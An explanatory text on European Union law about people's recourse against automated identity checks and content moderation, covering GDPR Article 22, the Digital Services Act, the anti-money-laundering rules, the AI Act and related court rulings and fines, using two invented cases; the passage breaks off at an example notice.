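# Human recourse against automated identity checks and content moderation under European law

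## Automated decisions about users and the European laws that apply

Companies use software to decide who may open an account, who may keep one and which posts stay online. An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, whether or not a human approves it. European Union law gives the people affected some rights to learn the reasons, have a human review the decision and challenge it outside the company. Recourse is any route by which an affected person can obtain an explanation, a review, a correction or compensation. These rights come from several statutes written for different purposes, so a bank customer's rights differ from a social media user's.

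The first of two invented cases is that of Mehret, a care worker from Eritrea who has just moved to Rotterdam for a job. She applies for a current account through a bank's app, photographing her passport and taking a selfie. Within a minute she gets a message that the bank could not verify her identity, though her passport is genuine. She tries twice more, in better light, and gets the same message, with no reason and no person to contact.

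Tomasz sells refurbished bicycles from a workshop in Gdańsk and finds most of his buyers through a social media account in his own name. One morning he cannot log in. The platform's software disabled the account overnight after classifying several of his listings as offers of stolen goods, although he has receipts for every frame.

The bank refused Mehret an account, so her employer has nowhere to send her wages and she cannot set up the rent payment her landlord wants. Tomasz loses years of posts and customer reviews, the messages in which buyers had agreed a price, and any sales he would have made while his account is shut. The bank was carrying out a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which anti-money-laundering law requires it to identify the customer, verify her identity and assess the risk she poses. The platform made a content moderation decision, a term that covers removing, demoting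 or demonetising content and restricting or closing accounts. Both are false rejections, because the bank's system refused a genuine customer and the platform's system refused lawful posts.

### The Charter rights at stake

Both cases involve the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights (European Union, 2016). Article 8 requires anyone who processes personal data to do so fairly, for specified purposes and on a legitimate basis, and it gives people the right to see their data and have errors corrected. This matters to Mehret, whose passport image the bank holds, and to Tomasz, whose account history the platform holds. Article 11 protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to impart information, and the closed account was Tomasz's main means of doing that. As a trader, he can also rely on Article 16, the freedom to conduct a business. Article 47 gives anyone whose rights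 under EU law are violated the right to an effective remedy before a tribunal. If the bank's software turned out to fail more often on darker faces, Article 21 would also apply, since it prohibits discrimination on grounds including race, colour and ethnic origin.

Citing the Charter to a bank or platform would do little for either of them, though, because Article 51 addresses it to the EU's institutions and to member states when they implement EU law, and does not mention banks or platforms. Article 52 also permits limits on these rights if the limits are set by law, necessary and proportionate, which is how a statute can require a bank to demand a passport.

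The companies have Charter rights as well. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU regulation on online intermediaries and platforms. *Chapter III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's annotated edition of the DSA's central chapter, reproduces a recital that lists the interests on each side. Users have freedom of expression, privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and an effective remedy. Providers have the freedom to conduct a business, including freedom of contract. Article 16, which protects that freedom, therefore helps both sides in Tomasz's dispute. In practice, a user who wants a decision changed starts from a statute, and courts use the Charter to interpret it.

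### Four laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union (2016) adopted as its main law on personal data, has the widest reach of the four. It binds controllers, the organisations that determine why and how to process personal data, and processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. Mehret's bank is a controller, and a specialist firm that checks passports for the bank would usually be a processor. The GDPR covers any wholly or partly automated processing of personal data, whatever the technique. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Article 22 restricts decisions that have serious effects and are solely automated, meaning that no person had a real influence on the outcome. Under Article 99, companies have had to comply with the GDPR since 25 May 2018.

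The GDPR protects natural persons only. Tomasz, trading under his own name, qualifies, but a limited company with the same bicycles would not.

The DSA has no such restriction, and the European Commission's *The Digital Services Act* lists better protection against unfair moderation as a benefit for businesses as well as citizens. The DSA binds providers of intermediary services, such as social media networks, marketplaces, app stores and travel platforms, with lighter duties for micro and small companies. Under Article 14, providers must describe their moderation tools in their terms and conditions, including algorithmic decision-making and human review, and must enforce those terms with due regard to users' Charter rights. A private company must therefore have due regard to Tomasz's freedom of expression when it enforces its terms against him. Article 12 entitles users to a way of contacting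 the provider that does not rely solely on automated tools, and Article 20 requires online platforms to run a complaints system.

The DSA has applied in full since 17 February 2024, though a handful of its articles have applied since 16 November 2022, according to *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the final provisions. The European Union's page on the DSA lists fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover among the enforcement tools.

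KYC checks are governed specifically by the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (AMLR), the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024). It binds "obliged entities", which include banks, other financial institutions, crypto-asset service providers and many other professions, from notaries to football agents. It regulates how they identify customers, assess their risk and report suspicions. Article 76(5) attaches conditions to automated decisions about customers, including human intervention and a right to challenge. Legislators chose a regulation because the existing rules are in a directive, which each member state turns into its own national law, and those laws had come to differ.

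The AMLR applies from 10 July 2027, except to football clubs and agents, to whom it applies from 10 July 2029. Mehret is applying in December 2026, before the regulation takes effect for her bank. The bank is still subject to Dutch legislation that implements the older directive, and she must base her claim to human involvement on the GDPR.

The AI Act mainly binds providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and market it under their own name, and deployers, who use one under their own authority. In Mehret's case the passport-checking firm would be the provider and the bank the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, reproduces the definition of an AI system, which requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. This makes the Act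 narrower than the GDPR in one respect, since a program that only rejects expired passports processes personal data but hardly infers anything. Where both laws apply, the AI Act leaves the GDPR's protections in place.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. An independent online guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts these delays at 16 and 12 months and calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary, since nothing already in force lapsed. The law firm COBALT reminds companies that the transparency duties of Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. But the duty of human oversight is one of the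 postponed high-risk rules, and content moderation is not on the high-risk list.

| Law | Type of decision | Form of human involvement | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention on the part of the controller | 25 May 2018 |
| DSA, Article 20 | Decisions on complaints against content moderation decisions | Supervision by appropriately qualified staff; not solely automated | 17 February 2024 |
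| AMLR, Article 76(5) | Automated decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to change the level of checks | Meaningful human intervention | 10 July 2027 (football clubs and agents: 10 July 2029) |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Outputs of high-risk AI systems | Human oversight | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |

### Three forms of human involvement

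The wording used for human involvement differs between laws, and sometimes within one. The AMLR requires "meaningful human intervention" in decisions about customers, and "adequate human oversight" before firms in an information-sharing partnership may share AI-generated material with each other. Across these laws, the phrases describe three different roles, which differ in when the person gets involved and whether they look at the individual case.

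A person can review the software's proposed decision before it takes effect. At Mehret's bank, an employee would see the failed scan before any refusal went out, and could compare the photographs by eye and open the account. Mehret might never learn that anything had gone wrong. However, staff would have to spend time on every case that the bank routes this way, including the many in which the software was right.

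Human review comes later, when a person reconsiders a single decision and can change it, normally because the user asks. The company spends time only on contested cases, but the decision has already taken effect, so Tomasz's account stays shut while he waits. A seller who does not know how to complain, or doubts that it is worth the trouble, gets no review.

With human supervision, qualified staff oversee a process that decides cases, without necessarily examining each one. A supervisor at the platform might notice that the stolen-goods classifier was closing bicycle shops across Poland and switch it off without opening Tomasz's file. Supervision can help a thousand users at once, but it can miss a single unusual case because one error barely changes the totals a supervisor watches.

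A company can combine all three forms, and a large platform probably has to, because nobody can approve millions of moderation decisions by hand. But one form does not replace another. Even if a bank employs a capable supervisor for its identity-check software, Mehret may still have nobody to look at her passport.

### The order of a recourse process

From the first decision to the repair of the system behind it, a complete process runs in this order:

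1. **Decision.** The software, alone or with an employee's approval, refuses Mehret or disables Tomasz's account.
2. **Notice.** The company tells the user what it has decided and why. For content moderation the DSA's name for this notice is a statement of reasons.
3. **Challenge.** The user disputes the decision and can add evidence that the software never had. Mehret might offer her residence permit, Tomasz his receipts.
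4. **Human review.** A person reconsiders the case. If a chatbot received the challenge, someone first has to get the case out of the chatbot's hands. Escalation means moving a case from an automated system to a person, or from one reviewer to a more senior one.
5. **Correction.** The company opens or restores the account. It also needs to clear the record behind the decision, or the same fraud marker may sink Mehret's next application.
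6. **Outside review.** If the company stands by its decision, the user can turn to a court or a data protection authority. Tomasz can also use an out-of-court dispute settlement body, a certified independent body that reviews platform decisions but cannot bind the parties.
7. **Quality review.** The company regularly checks a sample of its decisions or AI replies, measures the errors and corrects their causes, so that the next decision starts from a better system.

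Users do not have to try each remedy in order. The European Commission presents the platform's own appeal and the out-of-court body as alternatives, and describes the out-of-court body as faster and cheaper than going to court.

Quality review should be continuous and cannot rely on complaints alone. Article 15 of the DSA, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, requires providers above the small-company threshold to publish a report at least once a year. The report must give the number of complaints, the median time for deciding them, the number of decisions reversed, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. Readers can use the complaint figures to calculate the reversal rate, which is the share of challenged decisions that a review overturns. If Tomasz gives up and moves his shop to another site, that rate will not include the platform's mistake, but reviewing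 a random sample of all account closures could still find it.

### An obligation in several pieces

A "human in the loop" design lets a person step into each decision. The obligation to have "a human in the loop with escalation and quality review" comes from several EU laws rather than a single provision, and it varies with what the company does. For Tomasz's platform, it comes mainly from the DSA and also from the GDPR. For Mehret's bank, it comes from the GDPR today. The AMLR will add to it after 10 July 2027, as will the AI Act's oversight rules later that year if the bank's software falls into a high-risk category.

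Notice, challenge and some form of human involvement appear in the statutes more or less by name, but escalation and quality review mostly do not. Article 76(5) of the AMLR, for instance, requires human intervention "to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of a decision, but leaves the bank to decide which employee handles which cases and how to check whether that employee gets them right.

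## Which automated decisions give a right to human involvement

Article 22 GDPR limits which decisions a company may leave entirely to software. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging a person's behaviour on automated processing alone, and to a 1995 EU directive that extended the ban to other decisions.

Article 22 can help Mehret or Tomasz only if the company made a decision about them, software alone made it, and it had a legal or similarly significant effect. Three exceptions allow such decisions, but the company must then provide safeguards.

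Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the person objects. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment. The article's wording, a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, could otherwise suggest that it applies only when somebody invokes it. If Mehret's bank lets software refuse customers on its own, the bank needs an exception from the start, even for applicants who never complain.

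### Scores that count as decisions

The GDPR does not define a decision. Refusing someone an account is plainly a decision, but it is less obvious whether a score is one when one firm calculates it and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender turned down an applicant, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving a poor score. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, SCHUFA disclosed it and outlined the method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

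The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that nobody disputed that Article 22 covers refusals of credit or that SCHUFA's scores came from software. The doubt was over whether a score is a decision. On that question, the Court relied on the German court's description of lending practice, in which a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

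The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the lender would have to explain a calculation it had never seen, while SCHUFA, which knew the calculation, would owe OQ nothing under Article 22.

Whether a score is a decision therefore depends on how its buyers use it. The same score could be a decision if a bank follows it nearly every time, but only one input among several if a landlord also considers payslips and a reference. SCHUFA cannot determine from its software alone whether a score is a decision.

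*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, notes that the ruling extends Article 22 to service providers that generate a score. The case was about credit, so applying it to identity checks is an inference. Suppose the firm that checks passports for Mehret's bank returns a score for how well her selfie matches her passport photograph, and the bank refuses almost everyone below a fixed mark. Software has derived a probability from her personal data, and the bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Under the Court's reasoning, the score is then probably the decision, even if a bank employee clicks "refuse" whenever the score is low. Mehret would want to find out how often the bank departs from the firm's result.

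SCHUFA was the controller of its own scoring, but an identity-check vendor is usually only the bank's processor. Article 22 makes the controller responsible for human intervention, so Mehret should write to the bank, which cannot refuse on the ground that the vendor made the decision. If a vendor pools data from many banks to spot suspected fraudsters and decides for itself how to use that data, it looks much more like SCHUFA and would probably owe her the safeguards directly.

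### Decisions that software alone reaches

Article 22 does not cover a decision if a person had a real influence on it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, relies here on guidelines that its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, last revised in 2018. Under those guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and whoever oversees the decision must have the authority and competence to change it.

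The EDPB's consultation draft, *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), goes further by applying the phrase "draws strongly" from SCHUFA to a platform's own moderators. In SCHUFA, the phrase described one firm relying on another firm's score. If a moderator draws strongly on an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to remove a post, the draft treats the decision as solely automated. This is a demanding standard, since moderators are usually supposed to follow the recommendation. The Court has not yet said whether the phrase also applies when a company's own staff rely on a recommendation.

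A user has no Article 22 claim if a human had real influence on the decision. If a bank employee had compared Mehret's passport with her selfie, wrongly concluded that they showed different people and refused the account, she could not use Article 22 to demand that a second employee look again. She could still ask for her data and have errors corrected under other articles of the GDPR.

### Legal or similarly significant effects

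A decision has a legal effect when it changes someone's rights or contractual status. Rijo's examples are cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit. The term "similarly significant" is vaguer. Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples. The test in the 2018 guidelines is whether a decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact on them or, at its most extreme, exclude or discriminate against them.

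Refusing Mehret an account is close to the credit example, and arguably worse, because her employer cannot pay her wages without one. But her first failed scan would hardly have affected her if the app had accepted a second photograph a minute later.

Tomasz can point to a legal effect, because the platform stopped performing its contract with him when it disabled his account. If it had only removed one listing, he would have to show how losing it affected him. A single classifier can therefore produce some decisions that give a right to human involvement and some that don't.

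### The three exceptions and their safeguards

Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*).

A bank would probably try the contract exception first, but the difficulty is showing that the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. The 2018 guidelines interpret that word strictly, so a company cannot rely on the exception if an effective and less intrusive method is available. A bank with thousands of applications a day can argue that its staff could never compare every photograph. Mehret can answer that the software could still approve the clear matches and pass only the failures to an employee.

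For authorisation by law, the bank could rely on the Dutch act that implements the GDPR. Article 40 of that act permits automated decisions that are necessary to meet a legal obligation, unless they rely on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Because a bank must by law verify its customers' identity, it could invoke Article 40 for the comparison of passport and face, though it would again have to explain why the refusal had to come from software alone. Article 40 would not cover a fraud score based on how Mehret behaves in the app, because that would be profiling.

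Explicit consent must be freely given, so Mehret must be able to refuse without losing the chance to open an account. In practice the bank would have to offer another route, such as a branch visit or a video call with an employee, which is the kind of human alternative Mehret could not find.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) gives the user at least the right to obtain human intervention from the controller, express their point of view and contest the decision. If Mehret requests it, someone acting for the bank has to take up her case and hear her side, and she can ask for a different result. Under the GDPR's general deadline, the bank has one month to answer her request, which it can extend by two more in complex cases.

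A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain "suitable measures". Article 22(3) does not mention decisions authorised by law. The Irish Data Protection Commission's summary, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, says only that safeguards "may include" human intervention. In SCHUFA, however, the Court drew on Recital 71 and counted human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a right to challenge the decision among the measures that such a law must provide.

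If no exception applies, the user's position is stronger, at least in principle. The company was not allowed to decide by software alone, so it should have involved a person before the decision took effect.

Article 22(4) adds a further condition for decisions based on special categories of data, which include data on health and ethnicity, and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. A face match uses biometric data in this way. The bank therefore needs either Mehret's explicit consent or a law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest, even if it can show that its automated check is necessary for the contract.

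### Content moderation as an Article 22 decision

The scope of Article 22 is less settled in content moderation, where platforms make millions of decisions and many have little effect on anyone. A Dutch court has applied it to a milder measure than the one against Tomasz. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, shared a post on X about criticism of the European Commission's plans against child sexual abuse material. X's software associated the post with child sexual exploitation and made his account harder to find. The account stayed open, and X did not tell him about the restriction.

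In *Mekić v X*, the Amsterdam District Court held on 4 July 2024 that X's restriction of Mekić's account was a solely automated decision under Article 22 GDPR and that it significantly affected Mekić, who used the account professionally. The court ordered X to give him information about the decision. A day later, in separate proceedings, it found that X had breached its contract with him and the DSA's duties to give reasons and offer an effective point of contact.

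So reduced visibility can be enough, at least for someone whose work depends on being found. These are first-instance rulings about one man's circumstances, and someone who posts holiday pictures only for friends could not expect the same result. The rulings could help Tomasz because he also works through his account and lost access to all of it.

In its September 2025 draft of Guidelines 3/2025, the EDPB wrote that removing allegedly illegal content could significantly affect the user who posted it. It thought a significant effect was likely when a platform suspends people for repeated misuse. It also warned that some detection tools have rather high error rates, and that even a low rate produces many errors on a very large platform. According to the draft, users who complain under the DSA keep their GDPR rights.

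The EDPB (2026) reported that 18 of the 33 replies to the draft came from companies and business associations. Google's *Response to the EDPB on the draft Guidelines 03/2025* (2025) argued that very few moderation decisions should trigger Article 22. It noted that the 2018 guidelines reserve the article for seriously impactful effects, such as the denial of citizenship or the loss of a housing benefit. Google called it "highly unlikely" that removing content would ever affect someone in this way, and considered the loss of posting privileges relatively minor. It added that human review of every case was "neither possible nor desirable" at its scale.

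The comparison with citizenship works well for a deleted comment, but not for Tomasz, whose income depended on the account. The Amsterdam court also found a significant effect in a measure less severe than removal. Google has a point about scale, but it has more to do with whether an exception should apply than with how badly a decision hurts the user.

DOT Europe (2025), an industry association, complained that the Board had not explained why moderation would reach the threshold. It argued that most moderation decisions enforce terms to which users have consented by using the service. Article 22 requires explicit consent, so this kind of consent would not satisfy it. DOT Europe also objected that the Board's remark about error rates describes the technology at one moment and will become outdated.

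European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, argued in its *Consultation Response by European Digital Rights for the Draft EDPB Guidelines* (2025) that automated moderation cannot be presumed necessary when it creates new risks of error, discrimination and chilled speech. It also called for effective and informed human oversight, which it considered impossible where the operators themselves cannot understand the system's logic. EDRi's argument about necessity concerned the general rules on processing data, but if courts accepted it there, platforms would also find it harder to show that an automated removal is necessary for their contract with the user.

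Google's fallback position was that, if moderation did trigger Article 22, the Board should accept that the exceptions for decisions necessary for a contract or authorised by law would usually apply. Google argued that the DSA authorises automated decisions, because its definition of content moderation expressly includes automated measures, and that the reasons and appeal it gives users are suitable safeguards. Google also asked the Board to acknowledge moderation as a matter of substantial public interest, which would help platforms meet the condition on sensitive data.

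The Board adopted the final version on 17 September 2026, and on this point industry got much of what it wanted. The EDPB says the guidelines now recognise content moderation as being of substantial public interest and, through the DSA, subject to suitable measures under Article 22(2)(b), the exception for decisions that a law authorises. That recognition would have little purpose if moderation could never fall under Article 22. The Board also kept its broad view of what a decision is. The summary of the final text, the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), still leaves open whether showing someone particular content through a recommender system may be a decision under Article 22.

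The change has a drawback for Tomasz. If the DSA authorises the automated closure of his account, the platform did not have to involve a person beforehand, and he has to look for his safeguards in the DSA. Under SCHUFA, these should include human intervention. Article 20 DSA requires supervision by qualified staff, but it does not clearly guarantee that someone will review his file and receipts. A court could interpret Article 20 in the light of SCHUFA and require such a review, or it could treat supervision as sufficient.

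It is also uncertain how far the exception extends. The Board made the change in its section on notices, which are the reports people send to tell a platform about illegal content. Nobody reported Tomasz; the platform's software picked out his listings. Many other closures enforce a platform's own rules against legal content, which makes it harder to argue that the DSA authorises the decision. The guidelines do not bind courts in any case.

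### Account closure for platform workers

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, the largest in an Article 22 case. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while they were deactivated. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. Uber has ended the practices and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

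Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." The word "first" indicates that, in the authority's view, a person should have reviewed each decision before Uber deactivated the driver, and a chance to complain afterwards would not have made up for the missing review.

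Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, explicitly requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of a person performing platform work, and any other decision that harms the person equally. The rule protects the self-employed as well as employees. A driver does not have to prove that software acted alone or that the effect was significant, and the platform cannot rely on contract or consent. The rule also covers temporary suspensions, so an automatic block on suspicion of fraud would breach it even if an employee lifted the block the next morning. Under Article 11, the worker can then ask for a review of the decision, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

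Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state missed that deadline, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Until the national rules are in place, Article 22 remains the main basis for a claim.

The directive does not apply to Tomasz because it covers platforms that organise people's work, such as driving or delivery, and he sells his own bicycles through a social network. A courier has a right to a human decision before the platform closes their account, but a bicycle dealer does not, even if he depends on the app just as much for his income.

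### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the first two paragraphs of Article 22 as part of a Digital Omnibus on data rules, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 22 now gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The new text would instead allow companies to make such decisions only in the three situations that are now exceptions. It would also change the contract exception so that a decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether" someone could have made it without relying solely on automation.

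Rijo describes the Commission as trying to move away from interpreting Article 22 as a prohibition. The rewording shifts the emphasis, but "only where" still forbids everything outside the list, so the prohibition would largely survive. The clause on contracts would probably matter more. Today Mehret can argue that the automated refusal was unnecessary because an employee could easily have compared two photographs. Under the Commission's text, that argument would fail. She would still have a right to human intervention under Article 22(3), but only after the refusal and only if she asked for it.

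The Commission's argument is based on legal certainty. A person could in principle make almost any decision that software makes, so under a strict necessity test the contract exception would almost never apply, and companies cannot tell in advance whether they may rely on it. Someone who wants a loan or an account within a minute may also prefer a quick automated decision, especially if the application is approved.

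The main objection is that the necessity requirement now pushes companies to involve people before they harm anyone. Without it, users whom the software wrongly refuses would have to object, and many never will. Losing the words "the right not to be subject to" also matters, even if the legal result is similar, because a user can quote a right to a company more easily than a condition on the company's conduct.

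Since 5 February 2026, Rijo reports, UK law has generally permitted significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, except where they involve special category data. This goes considerably further than the Commission's proposal, which would keep the closed list of three situations in which such decisions are allowed.

Member states were unenthusiastic about the change at first, and early drafts in the Council, where their governments negotiate, dropped it. The Council agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The change can still return during negotiations, and the European Parliament has to approve the same text before it becomes law. Until then, the present wording applies, and a bank relying on the contract exception must still show that it needed to leave the refusal to software.

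## What the user must be told

A bank that relies on the contract exception must let Mehret contest its refusal, but the message on her phone doesn't tell her why she was refused. The software may have failed to read her passport, rejected her selfie as showing someone else, or matched her name to a fraud record. A sharper photograph would solve the first problem, but the second would require an employee to compare the faces, and the third would require a correction to the record. If the obstacle was a fraud record, her two further attempts in better light could not have helped.

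In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the rights to contest an automated decision and to comment on it cannot fully protect people who do not first understand the reasons for it. Users mostly have to ask for those reasons under the GDPR, while the DSA requires platforms to send them unprompted.

### Information before the decision and on request

When a company collects data from someone, Article 13 GDPR requires it to disclose any automated decision-making that falls under Article 22. The company must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences for the person. Article 14 requires the same when the company gets the data elsewhere, for instance from a credit agency. Mehret's bank would therefore have to tell applicants that software compares their face with their passport and may refuse them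 an account. Applicants receive this information before the check, so it cannot explain why Mehret failed.

After the refusal, she can use Article 15, the right of access. Article 15(1)(h) uses the same wording as Article 13 and entitles her to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. Article 15 also entitles her to a copy of her data. Under Article 12, the bank must answer concisely and in plain language, and the one-month deadline also applies.

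These articles do not clearly oblige the bank to send its reasons with the refusal, so Mehret has to know that she can ask. Recital 71 mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" as a safeguard, but recitals do not create obligations by themselves, and Article 22(3) does not mention explanation. The duty to explain the logic is certain only for decisions under Article 22. If an employee had a real influence on the refusal, Mehret might receive her data without an explanation of how the bank used it.

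### What an explanation must contain

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her a poor risk by automated means. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic behind the rating. The company challenged the order in court on trade secret grounds and lost in 2019, but gave CK no further information. It had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

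A Vienna court, asked to enforce the 2019 decision, appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data were treated the same. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

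The Court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. This duty applies however complex the model is, even if the company bought it and nobody there can explain it.

Sending the formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even an accurate list of weights would not have shown CK whether her age or her address had caused her application to fail. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, she might be told that she would have passed after two more years at the same address.

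Several changes might each have reversed the result, and a company could disclose only the least embarrassing one. Telling CK about her address, for example, would not reveal whether her sex had also counted against her. The company's duty to say which data it used should fill that gap if it answers honestly, but the ruling gives CK fewer ways to check its honesty than the expert would have given her. She can check that her own data are correct, and Dun & Bradstreet must explain why its actual rating differed from the one it sent her, but the Court did not give her a right to see other people's scores for comparison.

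The Court held that a company that thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot decide this in advance, so the Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. It also relied on Recital 63, under which protecting such secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

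The procedure is slow, though. The Court ruled in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won in the Austrian court, and the case then went back to a court in Vienna.

### Two fines for unexplained refusals

Data protection authorities can act without waiting for a court. In 2023 the Berlin authority (BlnBDI) fined a bank €300,000. According to the BlnBDI's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023*, the bank's software asked a credit card applicant for his personal details, income and occupation, combined them with data from outside sources, and rejected him without giving any particular reason. He had a good SCHUFA score and a high, regular income, so he questioned the result. The bank described its scoring method only in general terms and refused to say why it considered him a poor risk.

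The Berlin authority found breaches of the duty to process data transparently (Article 5), the right of access (Article 15) and the safeguards for automated decisions (Article 22(3)). It concluded that the man could not meaningfully contest the decision without reasons specific to his case. It expects a bank to give concrete information about the data and factors behind a refusal, and to show how its criteria applied to the individual customer. The authority applied this standard before the Court ruled in Dun & Bradstreet.

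In setting the fine, the authority counted the bank's high turnover against it. It also counted against the bank that it had deliberately designed its application and disclosure process this way, so the vague reply was not one employee's mistake. The authority gave the bank credit for admitting the breach and changing its processes, and the bank accepted the fine.

The Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company on 30 September 2025. The HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit. When they asked for reasons, the company did not adequately meet its duties to inform them and give them access. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and worked to improve its replies. This company also accepted its fine.

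Both authorities acted because explanations were missing. Neither account says that the refusals themselves were unlawful, or that the customers got their cards. The customers in both cases had good credit, so they had reason to suspect a mistake. An applicant with a patchy credit record might have believed the same uninformative answer.

### The DSA statement of reasons

Article 17 DSA requires the platform to send Tomasz a statement of reasons, without his having to ask, by the date the restriction takes effect. The duty covers every hosting service, even a micro business, as Husovec (2024) points out in *Fair Moderation Process*, a chapter of a book on the DSA. It applies when a provider restricts the visibility of specific content, stops payments, suspends or ends a service, or suspends or closes an account, because it considers the user's content illegal or contrary to its terms.

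Demotion counts as a restriction of visibility, so a platform may not hide someone's posts without telling them, as X did with Mekić's account. In Husovec's view, general changes to a recommender system, such as ranking all violent videos lower, would require only a general public disclosure. The platform would have to give individual reasons if it targeted particular items, for instance by importing a blacklist.

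The compliance firm Prighter reproduces the required contents in *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Under Article 17(3), a statement must contain at least:

- **The restriction (point a).** The platform must say what it did, for instance that it removed a post or closed an account, and where relevant in which territory and for how long.
- **The facts (point b).** It must give the facts and circumstances it relied on, including, where relevant, whether it acted on someone's report or on its own investigation. It names the person who reported the content only if this is strictly necessary. Husovec's example is a trademark claim, which a seller can hardly answer without knowing who claims the mark.
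- **Automated means (point c).** Where applicable, it must disclose how it used automation in taking the decision, and whether automation detected the content. These can differ, since software may find a listing that a moderator then judges.
- **The legal ground (point d).** If it considers the content illegal, it must cite the law and explain why the content breaks it.
- **The contractual ground (point e).** If it relies on its own terms, it must cite the term and explain why the content is incompatible with it.
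- **Redress (point f).** It must explain in a clear and user-friendly way how to challenge the decision, including, where applicable, through its complaints system, an out-of-court dispute settlement body and the courts.

Article 17(4) requires the information to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible in the circumstances, and to reasonably allow the user to use those routes effectively.

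Point (c) does not oblige the platform to explain how its classifier works, so Tomasz would need to make an access request under the GDPR to find out. The disclosure can help him make that request, because if the platform admits that software both found his listings and closed his account, it has supplied much of the evidence that the decision was solely automated.

Article 17 does not require a statement in three cases: when the content is deceptive high-volume commercial content (mainly spam), when the platform has no electronic contact details for the user, and when the platform is carrying out certain official orders, for which Article 9 has its own rules on informing the user. Platforms may generate the statements automatically, and Husovec expects the larger ones to do so. That is reasonable at their scale, but a template that gives only the name of a rule would not meet the standard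 in Article 17(4).

### Two notices for the same account

Suppose Tomasz finds this email on the morning he cannot log in:

> We have disabled your account because your activity broke our community rules. We take the safety of our users seriously.

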